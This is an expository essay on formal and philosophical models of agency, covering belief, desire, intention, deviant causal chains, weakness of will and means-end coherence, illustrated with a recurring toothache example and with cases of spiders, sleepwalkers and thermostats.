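# Formal models of agency: intention, motivation and means-end rationality

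## What an agent is

In philosophy and the social sciences, an agent is something that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. People are the standard example, but ecologists, economists and computer scientists also apply the word to animals, firms and programs. A formal model of agency is an attempt to describe, in logic or mathematics, what an agent believes, what it wants, and how the two lead to what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* traces the view of agency as intentional action back to Aristotle and Hume, and credits its modern form to the twentieth-century philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson.

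### Ana's toothache

Ana has a toothache and wants it to stop. She believes that a filling will stop it, she intends to have the tooth filled on Friday, and she foresees that the filling will hurt. This example introduces most of the vocabulary used in formal models of agency.

Ana's belief is a state that represents how things are, and it can be wrong. The ache might come from an inflamed sinus, and then the filling won't help. Her desire represents how things are to be, and moves her to make them that way. If the tooth keeps aching, her desire is unsatisfied, but she has made no mistake in having it.

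An intention is a commitment that settles what an agent will do. All through March, Ana could want her toothache to stop, and believe that a filling would stop it, without intending to have the filling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* uses a similar example, in which someone who wants clean teeth, and believes that this takes a dentist, will not move towards the dentist until she intends to go. Once Ana intends to go on Friday, she has settled whether to go and faces smaller questions, such as which bus to take.

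A dental patient acts when she walks into the surgery, sits down and opens her mouth. When the anaesthetic makes her lip droop, that merely happens to her. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws the same distinction between a person raising an arm to reach a book, which is an action, and a person's arm going up because somebody else lifts the wrist, which is not.

The pain is a side effect, a result that Ana foresees but does not intend. She isn't going to the dentist in order to be hurt, and if the pain never came, she would not think her plan had gone wrong.

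### The functional definition

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the definition from which much recent work starts, in their book *Group Agency* (2011). According to Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, they hold that three conditions are necessary for agency and jointly sufficient for it. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates them. An agent has:

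- representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are;
- motivational states, which encode its desires or goals;
- a capacity to act on both, so that it pursues its desires in line with its beliefs.

The definition is functional because it picks out each state by the job it does and leaves open what the state consists of. A pattern of firing neurons could do the job of a belief, and so perhaps could a memory register or a resolution in a company's minutes. List can therefore apply the definition to people, animals, robots and group agents, which are groups that themselves meet the conditions. The motivating example in the 2011 book is a robot.

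Pettit (2023) calls an agent a system that acts to bring about certain goals, whether fixed or flexible, and describes agency as a purposive and representational pattern that extends across possible as well as actual circumstances. Suppose Ana goes to the dentist with a toothache. That single trip doesn't display the pattern, which includes what she would have done in other circumstances. If the surgery had been closed, she would have rung another one, and if the ache had gone before the appointment, she might have cancelled. The pattern is purposive because her different routes lead to the same end. It is representational because her route depends on what she believes, even when she is mistaken. If she wrongly believed that the surgery had moved, she would turn up in the wrong street. A marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from wherever it starts, but its path doesn't depend on any belief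 about where the bottom is, and a matchstick in the way can stop it for good.

Pauer-Studer objects that the definition requires too little, because an agent must also consider whether it has a reason to act on a given desire. A robot's program fixes how it turns inputs into movements, whereas a person or an organisation has to choose how to deliberate, guided by norms and values that it accepts as its own. She concludes that the functional account explains how the robot moves but does not show that it is an agent in the full sense. List and Pettit introduce critical reflection later in their book, but she thinks that they never connect it to the functional account.

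Others object that belief-and-desire accounts require too much, since some simple organisms seem to act without representing anything. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) argues that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to say anything positive about more elementary forms.

Much of this dispute is about which systems should be called agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele answered a complaint much like Pauer-Studer's by saying that a theory of intentional action need not also be a theory of autonomous or wholehearted human action. List can give the same answer, and he does distinguish intentional agents from moral agents, which must meet a more demanding standard. A narrower version of Pauer-Studer's point still holds, since meeting all three conditions does not show that a system can assess its own ends.

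### Three principles and four cases

Accounts of agency tend to combine three separate claims, namely that agents act intentionally, that something motivates them, and that they choose means suited to their ends. All three hold in Ana's case, which makes them easy to conflate.

To act intentionally is to do something for a reason, but not everything an agent does has to be intentional. In a well-known example, you turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar, but only turning on the light was intentional. According to the most widely held theory, the causal one, an act is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way. Motivation requires less, since a system can favour one outcome over another without ever acting on it. The claim about means connects the end to the act, and it concerns means that the agent believes suit the end. If Ana's pain comes from her sinus, her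 choice was sensible given what she believed, even though she will still be in pain on Saturday.

List and Pettit's definition of an agent explicitly includes motivation, along with a minimal version of means-end rationality, but it does not treat intention as a separate state. List traces this belief-desire model to Hume and cites Michael Bratman's influential 1987 account, which adds intention as a third state.

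A simple thermostat has a metal strip that bends with the room's temperature, a dial that sets a target, and a switch that turns on the boiler when the room is colder than the target. On a generous reading, it has a representational state, a motivational state and a capacity to act on both. But its only response to cold is to turn on the boiler, even if the room is cold because someone opened a window. The target resembles what the philosopher Kim Sterelny calls a drive, a basic mechanism that can function as a desire does without representational content. So the thermostat has something like a motive, but no choice of means and no intentions. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, adds little because we can already predict what the thermostat will do from its wiring.

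Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that a spider walking across a table controls the movements of its legs, and that those movements have a purpose for the spider, unlike the coughs, sneezes and seizures that merely happen to a person. Butterfill's lecture *Mind and Reality* sets out the argument that Frankfurt built on this. Spiders' lives contain the same contrast between acting and merely undergoing something as human lives do, but spiders have no intentions, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders or in us.

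One of Butterfill's students asked how anybody knew that spiders have no intentions. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that bears on the question, using *Portia*, a genus of jumping spider that hunts other spiders. From the top of a tower, the spider could see two boxes, one with lures made from prey spiders and the other with pieces of leaf. A walkway led to each box, and shallow water, which *Portia* avoids, surrounded the platform. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down and walk directly away from it to find the start of the correct walkway. By then the experimenters had emptied both boxes, so the spider could no longer steer by sight of the prey. Each spider had a single trial and no earlier experience of the apparatus. In total, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the other. A later review, *Humans, fish, spiders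 and bees inherited working memory and attention*, reports a similar arrangement with fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spiders, in which the correct choices were statistically significant for every species.

This is good evidence that a spider can choose a means using a representation that it retains after the prey is out of view. Butterfill thinks that a capacity to plan is arguably not enough to show that spiders have intentions, though it makes it foolish to assume that they lack them. He also sees a difficulty for Frankfurt either way. If spiders have intentions, a premise of Frankfurt's argument is false, and if some other state guides them, it becomes doubtful that acting is the same thing in spiders and in people. Davidson would have denied that spiders even have beliefs, since he held that only a creature with the concept of belief can have them, but few philosophers now deny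 that animals act.

A sleepwalker can do many of the things a waking person does, but without part of the usual control. Sleepwalking affects roughly 2–4% of adults, according to *Sleep Deprivation Reveals Altered Brain Perfusion Patterns in Somnambulism*, and ranges from moving objects about to preparing food or getting ready for work. Suppose Ana gets up asleep on Thursday, walks to the bathroom cabinet and takes out the painkillers. Something seems to motivate her, and opening the cabinet is a suitable step towards getting them. Researchers disagree about whether she does this intentionally. *Clinical Features and Pathophysiology of Disorders of Arousal in Adults* classes such episodes as involuntary, though it calls some of them "semi-purposeful". *Unconscious Motives and Actions* treats them as actions that follow from very simple unconscious decisions. On that account, outside stimuli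 automatically trigger most of what a sleepwalker does, but the sleepwalker can still decide to start new sequences of action, without thinking further about the consequences. The second account seems to me to fit longer episodes better, which in rare cases include car journeys. Even on that account, the sleeping Ana lacks much of what intention gives her when she is awake, because nothing she decided earlier in the week guides her to the cabinet.

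An ordinary adult can satisfy all three claims but often doesn't. In the waiting room, Ana rubs her jaw without noticing. The philosopher Kent Bach has argued that acts of this kind, such as scratching an itch, can be too automatic to be intentional in any way. Or Ana may have both the motive and the intention to get a filling but fail to take the means, because she spends the morning tidying the kitchen and misses her appointment.

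### What a formal model adds

The sentence "Ana acts on her beliefs and desires" sounds complete. Writing it out shows how much it omits.

Suppose that Ana's ache comes either from decay or from her sinus, and that she can have a filling, which cures only the first, or take a decongestant, which cures only the second. Let *B* be the set of situations that she has not ruled out. Let *G* be the set of outcomes in which the ache stops, and let *o*(*a*, *s*) be the outcome of act *a* in situation *s*. Here is a simple rule for connecting them:

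Choose *a* only if *o*(*a*, *s*) is in *G* for every *s* in *B*.

The set *B* represents belief, *G* desire, and the rule the capacity to act on both. These conditions are explicit, so anyone can work out what follows. If *B* contains only decay, Ana has the filling. If an X-ray then shows a sound tooth, *B* contains only the sinus and she takes the decongestant, although her goal has not changed.

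The rule also has less welcome consequences. If *B* contains both situations, neither act is certain to work, so the rule permits neither. That is a poor result for someone in pain, and it suggests that the model needs degrees of belief. The rule also treats a painful filling and a painless one alike, because both end the ache and *G* distinguishes outcomes only by whether they do. Ana prefers the painless one, so the model needs degrees of preference too. Finally, the rule selects an act from whatever Ana believes and wants at the moment of choice, so it has no place for a decision that she makes on Monday and keeps to until Friday.

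Researchers can also test a model of this kind by keeping the goal fixed, varying the information, and checking whether the behaviour changes as the rule requires. In the *Portia* experiment, the experimenters did this by choosing at random which box would hold the prey, so the spiders received different information while their appetite for prey stayed the same on average.

The rule is an idealisation. It assumes that Ana has a complete list of acts and situations, works out every outcome without effort or error, and keeps the same goal while she does so. It leaves out the emotions, hopes, fears and subconscious states that, as List points out, human beings also have. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit economic theory's self-interested utility maximiser better than any individual human does.

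### Three uses of the same model

How much the idealisation matters depends on what the model is for. Suppose Ana has ruled out everything except decay, wants only for the ache to stop, and stays home on Friday anyway.

When people use the rule to describe behaviour, her staying at home is evidence against it. Economists use rational-actor models of firms this way. "Realist" theorists of international relations use them for states, and scholars have often modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategically rational players. Behavioural ecologists likewise use game theory to describe how animals behave. Where a model doesn't fit what its subjects do, the theorist should change the model.

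Someone else may take the rule as a statement of what rationality requires. Then Ana's staying at home is not evidence against the rule. Instead, Ana is open to criticism because she had an adequate means to her end and did not take it. This normative use needs a different kind of support, since how many people follow a rule cannot show that they ought to. Critics argue that following the rule is sometimes a mistake, as it is for a patient who is unsure where her pain comes from.

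An engineer can also treat the rule as a specification and build a program that books treatments by it. The model is then a plan for an agent that does not exist yet. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines artificial intelligence as the study of such agents, which receive percepts from the environment and perform actions. If the program books nothing when decay is the only possibility left, it has a bug. If it follows the rule but books painful fillings when painless ones were available, the code is correct and the engineer chose the wrong rule.

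## How beliefs and desires lead to intentional action

Even with her belief about the filling and her desire for relief, Ana might be going to the dentist on Friday for some reason other than the toothache. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for an agent to act on a particular belief and desire, and about whether a belief could motivate action without a desire.

### The question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe proposed that an act is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. If Ana is at the dentist and someone asks why her mouth is open, she can answer that the dentist needs to reach her tooth. If they ask why her lip is drooping, she can only mention the anaesthetic, which causes the droop but isn't her reason for it. If they ask why she is dribbling on the bib, she may say that she hadn't noticed. She is then refusing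 the question, so the dribbling is not intentional.

An answer to "Why?" often invites another "Why?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Anscombe's example of a man who is moving his arms up and down to operate a pump. He is pumping water in order to poison the people in a house, whom he wants to kill for the sake of world peace. Each answer describes the same movements by a further end, and together the answers show how he has ordered his means and ends. An act is intentional only under some of the descriptions that are true of it. If his strokes also make the pump squeak and he has no idea of it, he makes the noise unintentionally, like the person who alerts a burglar by turning on a light.

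### Reasons as causes

Ana's answers make sense of what she does. In the 1950s and early 1960s, some philosophers, most of them influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that making sense of an act was different from finding its cause. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect. He concluded that wanting or intending to signal a turn cannot cause someone to signal intentionally, because nobody counts as signalling intentionally without that want or intention. Davidson replied in 1963 that Melden had confused events with descriptions of them. A sunburn is by definition caused by the sun, so the word "sunburn" is logically linked to sun exposure. The exposure and the burn are still separate things, and one causes the other.

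On Davidson's account, a person who acts for a reason has a pro-attitude towards acts of a certain kind and believes that her act is of that kind. "Pro-attitude" is his broad term for wants, urges, moral convictions and anything else that can make an act attractive to an agent. For example, when Ana has an aching tooth filled, she wants to do something that will stop the ache and believes that having the tooth filled will stop it. Her desire and belief justify the act from her point of view, because they show what appealed to her about it. Davidson held that they also cause the act.

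Suppose that Ana's friend Ben works at the surgery's reception desk. She would like to see him and believes that going to the surgery is a way to do so. That desire and belief also make sense of her trip. Yet she might have gone only because of her tooth, with her wish to see Ben playing no part. She had both reasons, so having a reason doesn't distinguish the one she acted on. Davidson's explanation is that only her reason concerning the tooth caused her to go, and he challenged those who disagreed to find another difference.

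Some philosophers accept the challenge and hold that we explain an act by its goal, and that such explanations are not causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, in which Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. This test also gives the right result for Ana and Ben. But a causal theorist can use the same counterfactuals as evidence of a cause, so Löhrer and Sehon must add that something other than causation makes them true, and they appeal to the goal-directed structure of the act. It is hard to see what that structure could be in Ana's case, apart from the influence of her toothache on where she goes.

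### When the right causes work in the wrong way

Davidson also found the best-known difficulty for his own view. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and cause his hands to open, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

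The causal chain can also go wrong after the person acts. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, wanted his enemy dead, and caused the death, yet it seems wrong to call the killing intentional.

To deal with cases like the climber's, Mele (1992) requires that an intention be the proximate cause of the movement. The climber formed no intention to let go, so his letting go does not count as intentional. Nor would it count if he had formed the intention but was so shocked at himself that he let go before he could carry it out. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between every intention and the resulting movement, so the theorist still has to explain why shock breaks the connection when these intermediate steps do not.

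Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith ask whether the movement is sensitive to circumstances. A man who lets go on purpose will open his hands differently if the rope turns out to be sticky, and will change what he does if he notices that a latch fastens the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands would open in the same way regardless. This test identifies much of what is wrong in the example, but it may count too many movements as intentional. If a surgeon read a patient's intentions from her brain and moved her paralysed arm to match, steering round every obstacle, the arm would respond perfectly to circumstances, but it would still be doubtful whose act this was.

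Frankfurt argued in 1978 that theorists should look at whether the agent guides a movement while it is happening, not at what came before it. Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to intervene. The climber has no such control over his hands. But guidance is hard to define. If it means that the agent is in charge, the theory assumes the agency it set out to explain. If it means that a desire or intention keeps influencing the movement, the theorist still has to specify the right kind of influence, which was the original problem.

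The usual way to handle the man with the gun is to require that events roughly follow the agent's plan, since his plan did not involve the pigs. It is hard to specify how closely events must follow the plan. Suppose that Ana's ache stops on Friday only because the dentist notices an infection in the neighbouring tooth and treats that as well. She did not stop the ache intentionally if her plan was to have the original tooth filled, but perhaps she did if her plan was to let the dentist deal with it.

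The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution and notes that some philosophers doubt there could be one. Davidson himself gave up on a definition. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) recounts that a footnote in his 1963 paper anticipated sufficient conditions for intentional action, and that ten years later he reached a conclusion that contradicted it. This does not affect his argument about Ana and Ben, which was that a reason explains an act only if it also causes it. The climber and the pigs are evidence that causing the act is not enough to make it intentional.

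### Knowing what one is doing

In Anscombe's own account, which doesn't depend on finding the right kind of cause, an act is intentional partly because the agent has what Anscombe called practical knowledge of it. Ana has to look to learn what someone else is writing on a board, but she knows what she is writing herself without looking. Anscombe took from Aquinas the idea that such knowledge is "the cause of what it understands".

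Scholars dispute whether Anscombe meant "cause" partly in the ordinary sense. She meant at least that the agent's understanding of what she is doing determines which act it is and sets the standard for it. If Ana means to write "Friday" in her diary and writes "Thursday", the mistake is in her writing, and she corrects the diary. Anscombe's followers can also apply this idea to the climber. He finds his hands opening, and doesn't understand himself to be letting go in order to be rid of the weight.

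Davidson objected with the example of a man who presses hard on a page, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. The man has no confidence that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it.

Defenders of Anscombe answer that it depends on whether the man in Davidson's example gets another chance. If he can check the copies and go over the faint ones, he does know that he is making ten copies, just as someone can know that she is crossing the street before she reaches the other side. If he has only one attempt, ten good copies would be too much of a fluke to count as intentional. This is a good reply to Davidson's example, but it doesn't fit one from John Schwenkler, in which a man is filling a cistern and knows that several of the cisterns around him are broken, but not which ones. His happens to be sound. He is filling it intentionally and is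 fully in control, so his success is no fluke, but he can claim at most to think that he is filling it.

Davidson accepted a weaker version of the condition, on which an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description. The copier meets this version because he knows that he is writing. Sarah Paul argues that people infer what they are doing from what they intend, too quickly to notice the inference. If she is right, practical knowledge normally accompanies intentional action because agents have intentions and usually carry them out, and this knowledge cannot be what makes the action intentional. Paul has also argued that rivals of the causal theory face their own deviant cases.

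### Whether belief alone can move anyone

Each of Davidson's pairs includes a pro-attitude as well as a belief. Hume's followers defend the general claim that a belief never motivates anyone without a desire.

The claim concerns only motivating reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes from normative ones. A normative reason favours an act in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer. A motivating reason is what the agent takes to favour the act and what guides her in doing it. If Ana's ache comes from her sinus, she has a motivating reason to have the filling but, as far as the ache goes, no normative one. Humeans about motivation can therefore leave open what she ought to do.

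Michael Smith's 1987 argument for the claim uses a metaphor that philosophers often trace to a passage in Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he takes. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, he has bought the wrong things. Beliefs resemble the record and desires resemble the list. Smith explained the difference by what the two states tend to do. Ana's belief that her tooth is decayed tends to disappear when she sees an X-ray showing that it is sound. Her desire for the ache to stop persists when she notices that the tooth still aches, and it disposes her to do something about it.

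On this argument, having a motivating reason means having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit. Such a state is a desire, so every motivating reason includes a desire, along with a belief about how to satisfy it.

Critics of the last step suggest that a single state could both represent a fact and motivate action. Ana's conviction that she ought to look after her teeth, for example, might be enough by itself to move her to book an appointment. Smith replies that the conviction and the motivation can always exist separately. A depressed person may still believe that she ought to look after her teeth but no longer feel moved to do anything about them, so it is more natural to count the two as separate states. This reply is persuasive for ordinary convictions, although a critic can insist that the depressed person's conviction is no longer quite the same.

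Thomas Nagel had already made a different objection in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He granted that a desire is present whenever someone acts intentionally, but he distinguished desires that come over us, such as hunger, from desires that reasons produce. Suppose that Ana has no pain yet, but an X-ray convinces her that the tooth will ache badly by the summer. She now wants to book an appointment. On Nagel's view, the prospect of future pain can produce this desire, and the desire adds nothing to the explanation, because her having it follows trivially from the fact that she is moved to act.

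A Humean can answer that Ana must already have had a standing desire to avoid future pain, and that she only learned from the X-ray how to satisfy it. This may well be true of Ana, but the claim that it is true of everyone needs an argument. Smith's argument doesn't establish that claim, because it concerns what a motivating reason consists of, not where the reason came from. Nagel and Smith could both be right, since a desire may be present in every case of motivation and reasoning may have produced some of those desires.

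### Judging best, wanting most and intending

So far Ana has judged it best to go to the dentist, wanted to go and intended to go. On Friday morning she might still judge that going would be best, but dread the needle more than she cares about the tooth, and stay at home. This is weakness of will. She stays at home intentionally and for a reason, but against her better judgement.

Weakness of will seems to be a problem for a causal theory of action. If reasons are causes, one would expect the strongest reason to be the strongest cause, and then nobody could act against it. Davidson answers that the reason with the most causal power over a person need not be the one she considers the best grounds for acting. Ana's dread can therefore determine what she does without changing her opinion about what she should do.

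Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) shows the difference between intending to do something and wanting to intend it. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and by the afternoon you will already know whether you have been paid.

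You judge that having the intention at midnight would be excellent, and you badly want to have it. But you can also see that by tomorrow afternoon, drinking will bring you nothing except a day's illness. Kavka concluded that a rational person who sees this cannot form the intention, because she has plenty of reason to *intend* to drink but no reason to *drink*, and intentions depend on reasons to act. David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that intending to drink and then drinking leaves you far better off than doing neither. Even on his view, though, wanting to have the intention is not enough to form it. He and Kavka disagree about whether a plan can give you a reason to carry it out, which is a question for Bratman's planning theory.

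An agent can also intend something without judging it best. If a doctor's surgery offers Ana an appointment at nine or ten, and both suit her equally well, she can choose ten without concluding that it is the better time. Davidson once identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that an act is desirable. In his 1963 paper, he expected intending to be easy to explain in terms of acting with an intention. He later found intending the hardest notion of all and came to treat it as the basic one.

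### Which state makes the difference

If an intention is a state of its own, it should be possible to say what it contributes. Jaegwon Kim argued that mental states threaten to be idle. Some pattern of firing neurons is already sufficient to move Ana's legs, and that seems to leave nothing for her intention to cause. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that being sufficient for an effect is not the same as making the difference to it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, states their definition in terms of a person. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an act if two counterfactuals are true:

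- if the person did not have the mental state, she would not perform the act;
- if she had the mental state in other similar circumstances, she would also perform the act.

In symbols, with *M* for the mental state and *A* for the act, these are ¬*M* □→ ¬*A* and *M* □→ *A*. The arrow means that the right-hand side holds in all the closest possible situations in which the left-hand side does. On David Lewis's standard theory, no other situation is as close to the actual one as it is to itself, so the second counterfactual is true whenever the person has the state and performs the act. List and Menzies therefore count some slightly different situations as equally close, and the act has to occur in those too.

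Their drug example shows how the two conditions work together. Any dose of 150 mg or more cures an illness, no smaller dose does, and a patient who took 150 mg has recovered. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, since 200 mg would also have cured him, and "more than 50 mg" is not specific enough, because 100 mg would have failed.

Ana's intention to have the tooth filled on Friday meets both conditions. She would have stayed at home if she had not intended it, and given the intention, she would still have gone if the morning had been a little different, with rain or a later bus. Her desire for the ache to stop resembles "more than 50 mg". She had that desire all through March without going to the dentist, so it fails the second condition if an ordinary day in March counts as similar.

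The precise firing of Ana's neurons is like "exactly 150 mg". List and Menzies describe work by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, who recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can produce the same average. If the same holds for Ana, a slightly different sequence would have realised the same intention and she would still have gone, so the actual sequence fails the first condition.

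The result depends heavily on which circumstances count as similar. If they include a bus strike, Ana's intention fails the test too. The definition also has trouble when an agent has a second reason for the same action. If Ana would have gone to the surgery without the toothache, to see Ben, then her intention to have the tooth filled did not make the difference to her going, even if it was the only thing on her mind as she went. Nor does the definition exclude deviant causes. If the climber's wish to be rid of his partner would unnerve him in every similar situation, and he would otherwise have held on, then the wish made the difference to his letting go. List and Menzies were answering Kim, and their definition identifies which state made the difference, not whether that state worked in the right way.

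### Habit, skill and simple animals

Ana locks her front door on her way out without weighing any reasons, and a minute later she can't remember doing it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists dressing in the morning and driving to work among such routine actions, and adds animal cases such as a zebra grazing and a bird building a nest. All of this behaviour has a purpose. If action requires a belief, a desire and an intention, then either the zebra has all three or it isn't acting.

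In Ana's case, the causal theorist can reply that a desire can influence what she does without passing through her mind. She wants the flat to be secure, and if she knew that Ben was coming round in five minutes without a key, she would probably leave the door unlocked. Anscombe's question also applies, even if Ana says that she locked the door for no particular reason. It would not apply if she said that she didn't know she was locking it. The causal theorist's reply works less well for a habit that no longer serves its purpose. Someone who locks the door every time, even when she wants it open, is not obviously acting on any desire, and experiments on habit can test for this.

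The zebra's case needs a different answer. One option is to say that the zebra has a goal but doesn't represent it as a proposition. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, several researchers have proposed that animals, and people acting automatically, represent goals in a motor, perceptual or map-like format. A zebra could then aim at the grass in front of it without a belief that it could put into words. Another option is to limit the causal theory to intentional agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory is too demanding only if it is meant to cover all agency, and that the limited version is compatible with simpler kinds of agency that involve no representation. This is a fair reply, but it gives up Davidson and Anscombe's hope of explaining action in general through intentional action.

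Skill is harder to set aside, because skilled acts are often the most intelligent things people do. Goldwasser (2024), in *A Powers Framework for Mental Action*, discusses mental acts such as calculating and remembering. A causal theorist who holds that an intention controls each of these acts has to explain where the intention came from, since the thinker often made no decision. Goldwasser instead proposes that a skilled or habitual act is intelligent because it expresses a capacity the agent has shaped through training and practice.

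The same idea applies to skilled actions. A dentist eases off the drill as it nears the nerve, without stopping to decide. If asked why, she can say that she was getting close to the nerve, and a causal theorist will say that this belief caused her to ease off. But if asked why her ring finger shifted a millimetre at the same moment, she will probably say she didn't know it had.

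## Choosing means to an end

Ana intends to have her tooth filled on Friday. Her dentist sees patients only by appointment and stops taking Friday bookings at five o'clock on Wednesday. At ten to five on Wednesday, Ana knows all this and still intends to have the filling, but has no intention of ringing to book. Even someone who thinks fillings are a waste of money can see that something is wrong with this combination.

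### Means-end coherence

Philosophers call what is wrong means-end incoherence. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), an agent is incoherent at a given time if, at that time, she:

- intends to do *E*;
- believes that she will do *E* only if she now intends to do *M*;
- does not intend to do *M*.

Under this definition, an agent is incoherent only if she believes that *M* is necessary for *E*, not just that it is a means to *E*. If Ana believes that the bus would get her to the surgery but that she could also walk, she can be coherent without intending to catch the bus.

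The agent also has to believe that the means won't come about unless she intends it. The encyclopedia's example is a dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do so without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because it will come anyway if she removes the tooth, but she does need to intend to use her instruments, because she won't pick them up otherwise.

Whether someone is incoherent in this way also depends on timing. A new doctoral student knows that she will have to submit final paperwork in several years, but she needn't intend to do it today if she trusts herself to form the intention when the time comes. Ana is incoherent only because it is ten to five and she can't leave the intention for later. Joseph Raz concludes that people rarely have the opportunity to be incoherent in this way.

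A last complication is that people can believe things without being certain of them. Suppose a man believes that he will get to work on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do, but he sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Carlos Núñez has argued that he can rationally go on intending to arrive on time. Alternatively, arriving on time may now be only a goal of his, and no longer something he intends.

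### Wide and narrow scope

Ana can become coherent by deciding to ring the surgery. She could also give up the filling, or stop believing that she needs to book. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires her to ring or only requires her to avoid the combination. Write *I* for "she intends", *B* for "she believes" and *R* for "rationality requires". The two readings are:

Narrow scope: (*I*(*E*) ∧ *B*(*E* → *I*(*M*))) → *R*(*I*(*M*))

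Wide scope: *R*((*I*(*E*) ∧ *B*(*E* → *I*(*M*))) → *I*(*M*))

On the narrow reading, once Ana has the intention and the belief, rationality requires her to intend to ring. On the wide reading, the requirement applies to the whole conditional, and she can meet it in any of the three ways.

The choice of reading matters little for Ana, but it matters a great deal for a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then his own ambition makes it true that he ought to intend a murder. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Way makes the same point in *Instrumental Rationality* against the natural idea that you ought to take the means to your ends, since the means may be "wicked or crazy". The wide reading, which John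 Broome and others defend, avoids this result because the ruler can comply by giving up his intention to stay in power.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes how the problem can return. Suppose the ruler cannot give up either his ambition or his belief. Then he can be coherent only by intending the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and he ought to take any necessary means to doing what he ought, then he ought to intend the murder after all. A defender of the wide reading has to reject one of those two assumptions.

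Critics also complain that the wide reading treats all three ways of becoming coherent alike. If Ana became coherent at ten to five by persuading herself that the surgery takes people without appointments, this would be wishful thinking. A defender can answer that she would be violating a separate requirement, to believe what the evidence supports. This answer does not help if Ana instead gives up her end, getting the filling. She can then seem to have escaped the requirement to take the means rather than complied with it.

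### Kolodny's challenge and Bratman's reply

Even if coherence never requires a murder, Niko Kolodny doubts that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. His doubt depends on separating coherence from good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* illustrates the difference with astrology. People who call belief in astrology irrational usually mean that the evidence is against it, not that believers contradict themselves.

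Suppose Ana's ache comes from her sinus and her tooth is sound. She has no good reason to have the filling, and so none to ring. If she incoherently fails to ring, she avoids an unnecessary filling. It is hard to say what reason she had to be coherent here, apart from what Kolodny calls "psychic tidiness".

Being disposed to be coherent might help Ana in the long run, but a reason to have a disposition is not a reason to act on it every time. Kolodny also questions whether the disposition would help, since people can restore coherence by dropping a good intention as easily as by dropping a bad one. Another difficulty is that a reason for coherence would have to apply to beliefs and intentions together, but reasons for a belief are normally evidence that it is true, while reasons for an act are normally what is good or desirable about it.

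According to Kolodny, incoherence seems to be a mistake because an incoherent person who thinks about her situation will usually form a view about which attitude she ought to change. Anyone who then tells Ana that she is being irrational is only pointing out what she already thinks she has reason to do, and she may be wrong about that. The encyclopedia offers a counterexample. A woman intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the plan. Instead of giving it up, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is a necessary means. She has acted against her own judgement about her reasons, yet she seems to have satisfied some requirement. Kolodny could insist that she has satisfied nothing that anyone has reason to care about, but that would not explain why she seems to have satisfied a requirement.

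Bratman (2016) takes the challenge seriously. He notes that people often desire an end without desiring the means, and nobody finds this especially strange, so we need to explain why plans should be different. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) grants that the general usefulness of planning does not fully explain why an agent should be coherent in a particular case, and he appeals to self-governance. To govern her own life, Ana must have a definite position on what she is trying to do. At ten to five she has neither committed herself to the filling nor given it up. Her incoherence is therefore a failure to govern herself on this occasion, and Bratman thinks people have a reason to govern themselves.

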